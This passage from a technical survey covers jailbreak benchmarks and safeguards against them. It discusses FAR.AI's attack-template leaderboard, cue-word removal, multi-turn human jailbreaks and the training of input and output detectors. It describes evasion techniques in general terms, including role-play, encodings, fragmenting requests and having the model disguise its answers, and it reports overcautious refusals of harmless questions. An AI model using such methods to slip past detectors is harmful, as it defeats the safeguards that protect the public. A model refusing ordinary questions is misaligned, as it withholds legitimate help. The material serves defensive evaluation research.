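| 80% | 61.6% |
| 100% | 76.4% |

Measured success rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. FAR.AI calls a template a universal jailbreak only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. If the errors are evenly spread, a template would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75% on average, so the leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks.

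The undercount is likely to be worst in biology, where the judge missed about a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, even a template that always worked would score only about 67%. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because one older model, Grok 4.3, produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed 11.4% of successes.

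Two results with the same benchmark name can come from different tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that the original HarmBench disguises its harmful requests with 16 attack methods, while Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same requests undisguised and uses a different judge. A low score on the HELM version means a model answers plain harmful requests, but a high score reveals little about how it handles jailbreaks. MLCommons avoids this confusion by using the same judge with and without attacks, and calls the difference between the two scores the "resilience gap".

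### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard in July 2026 to compare the safeguards of leading models under the same conditions. Its researchers collected 67 known attack techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These included role-play, false claims of authority, text encodings and scripted follow-up messages. The researchers rewrote the techniques in a general form because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate publicly. A program then combined the techniques into templates. Hardly any of the techniques worked alone. Gleave compared the effective ones to "social engineering a rather credulous individual" and was surprised by how few were technical.

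The techniques can combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer, who favoured techniques that had worked before.

The harmful requests came in two sets of 180, each divided evenly among five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Requests in the first set state a harmful intent, while those in the second mention no bad purpose but ask for technical details that have little legitimate use. A jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote most of the requests, and outside specialists reviewed the technical set. The researchers used open-weight models to rate the drafts because proprietary models often refused.

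Testing every template on every request would have cost too much, so each template had to pass through three stages in each domain:

1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain.

The early stages discard few good templates. A template that would pass the judge for 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of clearing the first stage.

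| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-chosen templates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The red teamer's choices worked far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen templates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the two approaches found much the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. A low-effort random search can therefore show a developer where its safeguards are weakest, even though it greatly underestimates how many templates will get through.

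Without a jailbreak, models refused almost every request with openly stated intent. When jailbroken, they answered these requests nearly as readily as the technical ones. Gleave suggests, charitably, that developers don't bother to defend against stated intent because an attacker can leave it out, or, less charitably, that they have missed an easy improvement.

FAR.AI reports the results as the attacker's cost because a count of jailbreaks depends on how many templates the researchers tried. If testing a template costs $c$ dollars and a share $u$ of templates are universal, finding one costs about $c/u$ on average. FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for redundant templates. Where no template succeeded, FAR.AI gives a statistical lower bound on the cost.

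The $14,000 figure is the minimum cost for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, not the price of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding no successes among 1,000 random templates is still compatible with up to 0.3% of all templates being universal, which would be about 300,000 in a space of 100 million combinations.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, describes the $58 figure as the price of an attack that works in every domain, but the technical report counts any template that is universal in at least one domain. The cost was $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber.

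FAR.AI lists several limits:

- The templates are fixed. The test excludes attacks that change in response to the target's answers, which work better against strong safeguards but cost more.
- The researchers tested chat responses, so the results don't cover models that carry out tasks with tools.
- The judge checks whether an answer is detailed and relevant but not whether it is correct.
- Specialists disagreed about some chemical and explosives requests, which may have legitimate uses.
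- The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

Researchers disagree about how much the lack of an accuracy check matters. Gleave cited an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and later Anthropic work that found almost no loss in newer models. As Gleave concluded, a developer can't safely assume that a jailbroken model will give bad advice.

The first version does not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, and it is still working out a fair standard for them.

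The gap between the four developers was similar for the older models they had replaced or were about to replace. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 yielded a universal jailbreak. Grok improved only in biology, where the number of expert-chosen jailbreaks fell from 10 in version 4.3 to none in version 4.5. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out.

By November 2026 OpenAI and Google had released newer models than those in the July ranking. Gray Swan found that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded on 1.4% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI's model again did better than Google's. These are success rates per attempt on a different test, so they don't show whether either company has improved since July.

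### Counting refusals of harmless requests

The leaderboard contains no harmless requests, so it does not penalise overcaution, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Gleave, for example, described asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being switched to a less capable model because the question touched on biology.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026. It developed the index alongside a list of risks drawn up with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners. The index combines five tests and covered 56 models at launch. Four of the tests are adapted from public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when prompts use common attack techniques.

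Together, the public tests check whether models answer harmful prompts and whether they refuse harmless ones. *FORTRESS* (2025) contains expert-written attack prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. OR-Bench tests whether models wrongly refuse prompts that are sensitive but harmless.

The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. This weighting can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a simple average, B scores higher, with 92.5 to A's 84.5. If refusals count for 80% of the score, A scores higher, with 93.2 to B's 91.0. A hospital choosing a chatbot for questions about drugs might reasonably prefer B, so it would find the two separate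 rates more useful than the combined score.

Artificial Analysis tries to reduce disagreement about what counts as harmful by starting with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves bias, manipulation and privacy for later versions, because the right answer often depends on judgement or context.

The index also tests models as an attacker would encounter them. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where detectors may block a request before the model answers. It tests open-weight models without detectors, since anyone who downloads one can leave them out. This setup is realistic, but a lower score for an open-weight model may reflect the missing detectors as much as weaker training.

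### Cue words and ambiguous requests

Even with a perfect judge, a test can measure something other than resistance to misuse. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests that later sets have borrowed from, rely heavily on words that make bad intent obvious. For instance, the phrase "without getting caught" appears repeatedly, though few criminals would state their intent so openly.

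The sets also contain many near-duplicate requests, so they provide fewer independent tests than their size suggests. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items are near-identical to another item at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has much less duplication, with 16% of items duplicated at 0.85, but this is still more than the 3.5% in its mathematics comparison sample.

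Golchin and Wetter then removed the cue words while trying to keep each request's intent and details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose sharply:

| Test set | Original requests | Without cue words |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The authors conclude that the models had been reacting more to the wording than to the intent. The results support this, but they could also be explained by the change in the requests themselves, since removing the signs of bad intent from a request may make it one that a model should answer.

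*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from StrongREJECT, a request for a bot that posts hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", it becomes a request that any developer would allow. The answer would still help someone who wanted to spread hate, so a judge might count it as a successful attack. Yet refusing the reworded request would make the model useless to many ordinary programmers.

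ClearHarm, also from FAR.AI, is meant to avoid this problem by using requests that have no legitimate use. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest categories of request that a model should always refuse, then chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The same model wrote the requests, with instructions to avoid dual-use information and to keep the same mix of sentence types in each category. The resulting set has 179 prompts. In FAR.AI's internal tests, many jailbreaks that had looked very effective on older sets were much less useful on this one, probably because some of their earlier successes were answers to softened requests.

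ClearHarm's obviously harmful requests reduce the risk of counting acceptable answers as failures, but they are also easy to recognise, so a model's safeguards are most likely to catch them. Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests are harder to recognise, but acceptable answers to them are more likely to be counted as failures. FAR.AI tried to avoid both problems in the technical half of its leaderboard by using requests that are harmful because of the information sought, however they are worded. Specialists have to write and check these requests, and they didn't always agree on the chemistry.

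### People and automated attacks in 2024

Most of these tests use single messages or fixed follow-ups. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, showed in 2024 how much such tests could miss. It compared experienced human red teamers with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Both attacked versions of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with different defences added.

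The automated attacks each used a single message, while the human attackers could hold a conversation and adjust to the model's replies. Up to three people worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and other people and GPT-4o checked their successes.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activity | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
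| LAT, which trains the model on attacks on its internal activity | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which trains the model on its outputs | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

RR and LAT were almost equally strong against the best automated attack, but human attackers broke LAT far more often than RR. A fourth defence, the closed system Cygnet, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, but human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these two Cygnet results directly because the tests differed.

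The people in the study had several turns and the programs had one, so the results can't separate the effect of human skill from that of conversation, and they don't show that people are better attackers than programs in general. They do show that a ranking based on one kind of attack may not hold for another. The team released its successful attacks, apart from some sensitive material, as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 537 conversations.

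More recent tests often include conversations. Cisco, which tested 15 models, recommends a manual review whenever the success rates of single-message attacks and conversational attacks on a model differ by more than 15 percentage points.

### Ageing and contamination

A published test becomes less informative over time. Language models train on text from the internet, which may include the test's prompts and discussions of how models should respond. A developer may also deliberately train a model to refuse those prompts. Either way, the model can learn to refuse familiar wording without learning to refuse the same request in a new form. This problem, called contamination, inflates test scores.

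Scores on several public safety tests were close to the maximum by late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results for six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All six scored at least 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests and at least 0.96 on a test based on Anthropic's red teaming. Their HarmBench scores varied more, from 0.40 to 0.98.

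Near-perfect scores may come from contamination, but the models may also have become safer, or the tests may always have been easy. Researchers can check by testing the models on new prompts of equal difficulty, or by keeping some prompts private from the start, as Scale AI does with part of FORTRESS.

Zhang and colleagues' *Jailbreak Distillation* offers a way to replace a test before it becomes outdated. The researchers ran existing attack methods on four small open models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and produced a large pool of attack prompts. They then picked the prompts that worked on the most small models and tried them on other models, including larger, newer and proprietary ones. Every model gets the same prompts, so the comparison is fair, and the compute-heavy attacks run only once. To replace the test, its makers can repeat the process with new attacks or new small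 models.

The table compares ways of choosing single-message prompts, using results from ten models that weren't used to make the test. "Pairs told apart" is the share of model pairs whose success rates had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

| Prompts | Average success rate | Pairs told apart | HarmBench requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's plain requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
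| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that broke the most small models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| A mixture of the last two methods | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

Prompts that worked on small open models also worked on models that the prompts' makers had never attacked. In a wider check, the results carried over to 13 models. The method therefore takes little compute, and an attacker could also use small models to prepare attacks on large ones.

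The prompts with the highest success rate were the least useful for distinguishing between models, and prompts chosen at random from the pool distinguished more pairs. A less successful set is therefore better for comparing models.

The researchers chose these prompts because they had succeeded, so the 81.8% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary attack would work. Renewing the prompts also has limits, because a new version built from HarmBench has the same subjects and many of the same cue words, and rerunning the same attack methods will tend to produce the same kinds of attack.

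### What a fixed set of prompts can prove

Old prompts can still expose a weakness. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that it worked unchanged. Contamination would have made the model more likely to refuse, so it can't explain this result. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, so the exact success rate hardly mattered.

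A low but non-zero rate needs more care. At its measured error rate, FAR.AI's judge would wrongly flag about 23 of every 1,000 harmless answers, so someone has to read the flagged answers before treating them as evidence of a weakness. But a single confirmed harmful answer is evidence of a weakness, however many other prompts the model refuses.

No fixed set of prompts can prove that a model is safe. Testing more prompts of the same kind can lower the upper bound on the attack success rate, but the results won't show how the model would respond to a technique missing from the set, or to an attacker who adapts to its defences. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, a developer fails if known and easily found attacks reliably get dangerous help from its model, and passing means only that the model withstood those attacks.

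## Training detectors and refusals on generated attacks

A blue team can use a corpus of attack prompts to build a defence in two ways. It can fine-tune the main model (train it further) to refuse the attacks, or it can train a separate detector that reads the conversation and blocks attacks. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the main model when they tested WildJailbreak.

Fine-tuning does not increase the compute needed to answer a request, but it changes the weights the model uses for all its other work. A detector uses extra compute on every request, but its developers can retrain it without changing the main model. It also creates a new point of failure. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small detector for Russian and English and notes that when a detector goes offline, its operator has to let everything through or block everything.

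Anthropic uses both methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why the company added detectors to a model that already had refusal training. Refusals learned by fine-tuning on successful attacks didn't carry over reliably from ordinary text to computer code, and models with refusal training remained vulnerable to several known universal jailbreaks.

### Scores and thresholds

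To train a detector, a developer needs texts with labels, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. The developer usually starts from an existing language model and adjusts it until its score $s(x)$ for each text $x$, a number between 0 and 1, comes close to the label $y$. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\,y \log s(x) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - s(x)\big)$$

Confident mistakes cost the most. An attack that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total error, and one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6.

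Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, get the score for IBM's detector of that name from a yes-or-no question. The detector reads a text and a definition of a risk, and has to answer whether the risk is present. The program looks at the 20 likeliest first tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer, adds up the probability of every form of "yes" and of every form of "no", and computes

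$$s = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}$$

The developer then picks a threshold $\theta$, and the detector flags every text with $s(x) \ge \theta$. Suppose a story that hides a request for a forged sick note scores 0.8, and an innocent story about a doctor scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 flags both stories, 0.7 flags only the attack, and 0.9 flags neither. Raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms and increase missed attacks.

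Sharma and colleagues first set three limits on false positives, then tried many pairs of thresholds for their two detectors and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The detectors could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and the whole system could wrongly block at most 5% of single WildChat messages.

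Moving the threshold doesn't help when harmful and harmless texts get similar scores. Oblakov and colleagues searched for the best single threshold across three test sets and found 0.532, which improved on the default of 0.5 by less than 0.001 on their accuracy measure. Their detector ranked texts less accurately in English, which changing the threshold can't fix. A randomly chosen harmful text outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 98.5% of the time on one Russian set, but 88.8% of the time on an English set.

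### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs produces 95 true alarms. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 requests, which makes about 5,000 false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

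$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be real.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it only declines to answer, it wrongly refuses one harmless user in 200. If a human analyst reads each flagged conversation, the analyst reads more than 50 for every attack found. If the service closes accounts automatically, 98% of the closures are mistakes.

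Benchmarks understate the problem because such a large share of their items are attacks. On a pool of public tests in which roughly four in ten items were harmful, the larger Granite Guardian model caught 73.5% of the harmful items, and 78.1% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%, which on the million requests would mean some 140,000 false alarms for 74 true ones. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the test items, so the real number of false alarms would be lower, but the share of correct alarms would still fall below 78.1%.

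A detector's false positive rate also depends on the kind of text it is given. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of plainly written Russian requests, but it flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%) in a set that Oblakov and colleagues had held out until the end. The replies were in-character continuations of attempted jailbreaks, and some of them were refusals.

To reduce false alarms, a service can send flagged requests to a second detector instead of refusing them at once. If the second detector caught 95% of the 95 attacks and flagged only 1% of the 5,000 false alarms, about 90 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless request that one wrongly flags is more likely than average to be flagged by the other.

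### Harmless look-alikes

*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) compares its own detectors with existing ones, and its results show that a test made only of attacks can be misleading. Prompt-Guard-86M, a detector from Meta, scored 0.997 out of 1 on such a test, but it did so by flagging nearly everything, including an average of 98.1% of prompts across four harmless sets. The strongest JavelinGuard model scored 1.000 on the attacks and flagged 5.2% of the harmless prompts. Its perfect score is also weak evidence, because its training data included prompts from the same attack tool, but its lower rate of false alarms is a real improvement.

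Training a detector on look-alikes, which are harmless examples written to resemble the forbidden topics, helps it catch attacks as well as spare harmless users. If this training lowers the scores of harmless texts, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues trained detectors with and without look-alikes and found that including them raised robustness by over 40%. Both versions had the same pool of ordinary harmless text, so ordinary text was no substitute for look-alikes.

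Padhi and colleagues generated harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones for Granite Guardian, using the ten categories behind XSTest, such as words with two meanings and questions about historical events. To vary the answers to harmless prompts, they told the answering models to comply in some cases and refuse in others. Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful topics with harmless ones, such as illegal drugs with pharmacology. They applied the same disguised spellings to harmful and harmless texts, which stops the detector from treating odd spelling as a sign of an attack.

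That last measure only partly worked. Over six rounds of added data, when HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught more disguised attacks, it also tended to block more disguised harmless requests, and vice versa. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so the cause could be either the data or the model's size.

Sharma and colleagues had a program generate attacks along with harmless questions on the same subjects. They found that the harmless questions were too similar to the forbidden categories, which made the training data noisier, so they left both the generated attacks and the questions out of the training data for their later detectors.

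People also find jailbreaks hard to label. IBM had three people label each example for Granite Guardian, and when labelling prompts, they agreed less about jailbreaking (0.725) than about any other category, all of which scored above 0.81. Datta and Rajasekar say a public test is wrong to label one prompt a jailbreak. The prompt is a long academic request about translating a novel, but it also tells the model to override earlier requests. It contains an attack technique but no harmful request, so a blue team has to decide whether its detector should look for attack techniques or harmful requests.

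### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's detectors are the best-documented case of training on generated data. They are meant only to stop universal jailbreaks that would give a non-expert detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content the detector should block or allow. The version for chemical weapons forbids, among other things, help with acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows school chemistry, cleaning products and cooking. It also lists phishing and counterfeiting as content to ignore, because this detector is meant to identify only information about chemical weapons.

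Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests for every category on both lists, and then wrote answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals.
2. Programs and language models altered these examples. They translated and paraphrased them, applied known attack techniques and combined several changes at once.
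3. For some versions, a language model read descriptions of known techniques and wrote new attacks, including long conversations. The researchers kept an attack only if it drew a harmful answer to the original question, because training on weak attacks had made the detectors worse.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

The researchers did not always use the new attacks from the third step. When they did, those attacks and the harmless questions that balanced them generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Most of the disguised examples came from applying known changes to plain requests.

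The system has two detectors. The input detector reads the request before the model answers. The output detector reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, so users don't have to wait for a complete check. After each token $t$ it estimates $p_t$, the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

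BCE is the cross-entropy error from above, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $L_{\text{text}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards ordinary text prediction to keep the detector from overfitting. In 1.17% of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts checked, the output detector stopped the answer only after harmful details had appeared.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No single report had more than five answers in full detail.

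Many of the better reports scored well partly because of weaknesses in the judge. Participants found that they could reword a question until it was nearly harmless, or get very long answers that earned marks by mentioning many things. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the detector had raised an alarm.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built cheaper detectors with a much longer list of harmless topics, and tested a version for chemical weapons:

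| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked, without detectors | 14% |
| Jailbreak attempts blocked, with detectors | over 95% |
| Increase in refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra compute | 23.7% |
| False positives on MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| False positives on GPQA chemistry questions, which are harder | 26.05% |

The 5,681 jailbreak attempts used techniques that the researchers had left out of the training data. The increase in refusals amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations. The last two rows show that a detector can block a quarter of a specialist's questions while hardly affecting the average user.

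Paid attackers spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, not the cheaper detectors with the low refusal rate. The researchers replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against several set-ups. The prompts got harmful answers 16% of the time from a model with no safety training and 14% of the time from one trained to refuse. An input detector reduced the rate to 2%, and both detectors together reduced it to 0.5%. Improved detectors did better still, but wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. That is more than four times the 0.38 points in the table, probably in part because these detectors covered several kinds of weapon instead of one. The prompts were also written to beat the prototype, so they are a weaker test of its replacement.

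Sharma and colleagues also estimate what imperfect protection could be worth. They imagine a project of 50 steps that must all succeed, with a 95% chance per step for someone who has a full answer and 50% for someone with half the detail. Their most successful participant got full answers to six of the ten questions across all reports, so they assume full answers for 60% of the steps. In a typical case 20 steps then have the lower chance, which divides the odds of finishing by

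$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^{20} \approx 380{,}000$$

That number depends on treating each step as a single independent try. Someone who could repeat a failed step, or ask again, would lose far less.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the earlier design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input detector by scattering it in pieces through a longer text. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output detector could not recognise because it never saw the question.

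Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the loss varies so much, the researchers expect that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, a detector that reads the answer together with the question. It proved harder to beat but cost 50% more than the pair it replaced. They therefore put a small detector in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the large one. In the final version they replaced the small detector with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's own internal activity:

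$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers inside the model at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a separate small detector needs about 21,000 times as much computation per token as the probe.

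Training the probe raises a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful answer may open harmlessly. A plain average over all tokens would push the probe to call the opening harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, which stops one odd word from setting off an alarm, and then weight the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

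The tokens that the probe scores as most harmful account for most of the error. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer without penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer adds a large penalty.

When the probe flags an exchange, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores. To remove false alarms, a second check needs to make different mistakes from the first, and the mistakes of the probe and this separate detector differed more than those of two separate detectors.

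The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals of real traffic | Compute, with the 2025 design as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
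| Small detector, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then large detector | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the responses. For every million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the next stage and the system would refuse 500.

Two of the paper's headline comparisons use baselines that favour the system. The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, and the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points of the earlier paper, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in compute is large against either baseline, but the improvement in refusals over the rebuilt version is modest.

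The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table, because it rests on few successes. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The queries also aren't independent, because attackers build on their earlier attempts. In addition, the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

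The effort needed to find attacks is better evidence. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Participants had also found no such attack on the version without a probe, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools.

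### Rapid response

Anthropic's method starts from a list of forbidden content, while another approach starts from attacks that have already happened. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* that developers should also learn to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after seeing it, because nobody had built a defence that stopped them all.

The researchers simulated this with six known attack methods and three main models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones. A detector, Llama Guard 2, screened the prompts sent to each model. For each method, they took one or a few successful attacks and had a language model write 1,000 variants in the same style for other harmful requests. They retrained the detector on these variants and on harmless WildChat messages, then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

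With one observed example of each method, the retrained detector cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions meant to imitate attackers who adapt. The researchers also tried four other defences using the same examples. One, automatically written text patterns, did nearly as well on attacks of the same kind but lost much more of its effect on altered ones.

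The variants account for much of the gain. Retraining on the observed example alone left an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% for the full set. The researchers repeated that example until the two training sets were the same size, so the gap came from the variety of the examples. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

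Refusals of harmless messages barely rose, but Peng and colleagues measured them on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training data. They acknowledge that this overlap probably explains part of the result.

Rapid response can work only after someone has noticed the attack, and the experiment assumes that a slower check will later identify harmful answers. On a real service, that check faces the base-rate problem, because the first example of a new attack may be one conversation in millions. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to do well when an attacker needs to use a jailbroken model for a long time, because the developer has time to react. The update comes too late if a single answer can do great damage.

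*DARWIN* (2026) observes that Granite Guardian and similar detectors still learn from a fixed dataset and do not change once in use. A few newer systems keep learning. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposed a detector that updates as attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports on a commercial detector with 1.7 billion parameters that has gone through six rounds of updates, each in response to a confirmed new threat.

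*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers, for example every week or month, and adds them to its stores of examples without waiting for attacks on its own users. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, as a rough guide to quality. This kind of defence depends on other people publishing their attacks.

### How much of the data is synthetic

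Researchers often describe training data as "synthetic" without saying who or what wrote it. JavelinGuard's training set has 120,021 samples, of which 75,250, or 63%, are safe. Datta and Rajasekar took many of the samples from public attack collections and added what they call synthetic data. Some of that data came from scripts and a language model, but some consisted of difficult borderline cases that people wrote by hand, which wouldn't usually be called synthetic.

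Individual examples in Granite Guardian's training data combine human and machine work. Padhi and colleagues took 7,000 human-written opening messages from earlier red-teaming data, had language models answer them, and paid people to label the results. They then had people label 1,000 further examples that were hardest for an early version of the detector to classify. Language models also wrote harmful requests from a list of risks and disguised them with 24 attack techniques. People labelled about 2,000 of the generated pairs.

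HiveTraceGuard-Pro has the most detailed accounts. Its training set has 464,092 rows, 58.5% of them safe, and the share that counts as synthetic depends on the definition:

| What counts as synthetic | Rows | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the team generated with a language model | 5,300 | 1.1% |
| The above, plus harmful requests placed in existing jailbreak templates | 24,698 | 5.3% |
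| The above, plus existing text with mechanically altered spelling | 72,119 | 15.5% |
| The above, plus rows that came from other datasets already tagged as synthetic | about 110,000 | about 24% |

Even 24% is too low if every text written or translated by a machine counts. The set includes machine translations of English safety data. UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT, is also labelled "real" in the set's list of sources.

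The 1.1% consists mostly of 4,700 rows that contrast harmful with harmless text. The team chose each label first, then used versions of the Qwen model with the refusals removed to write the text. An automatic check rejected texts that didn't match their labels, and people revised those texts.

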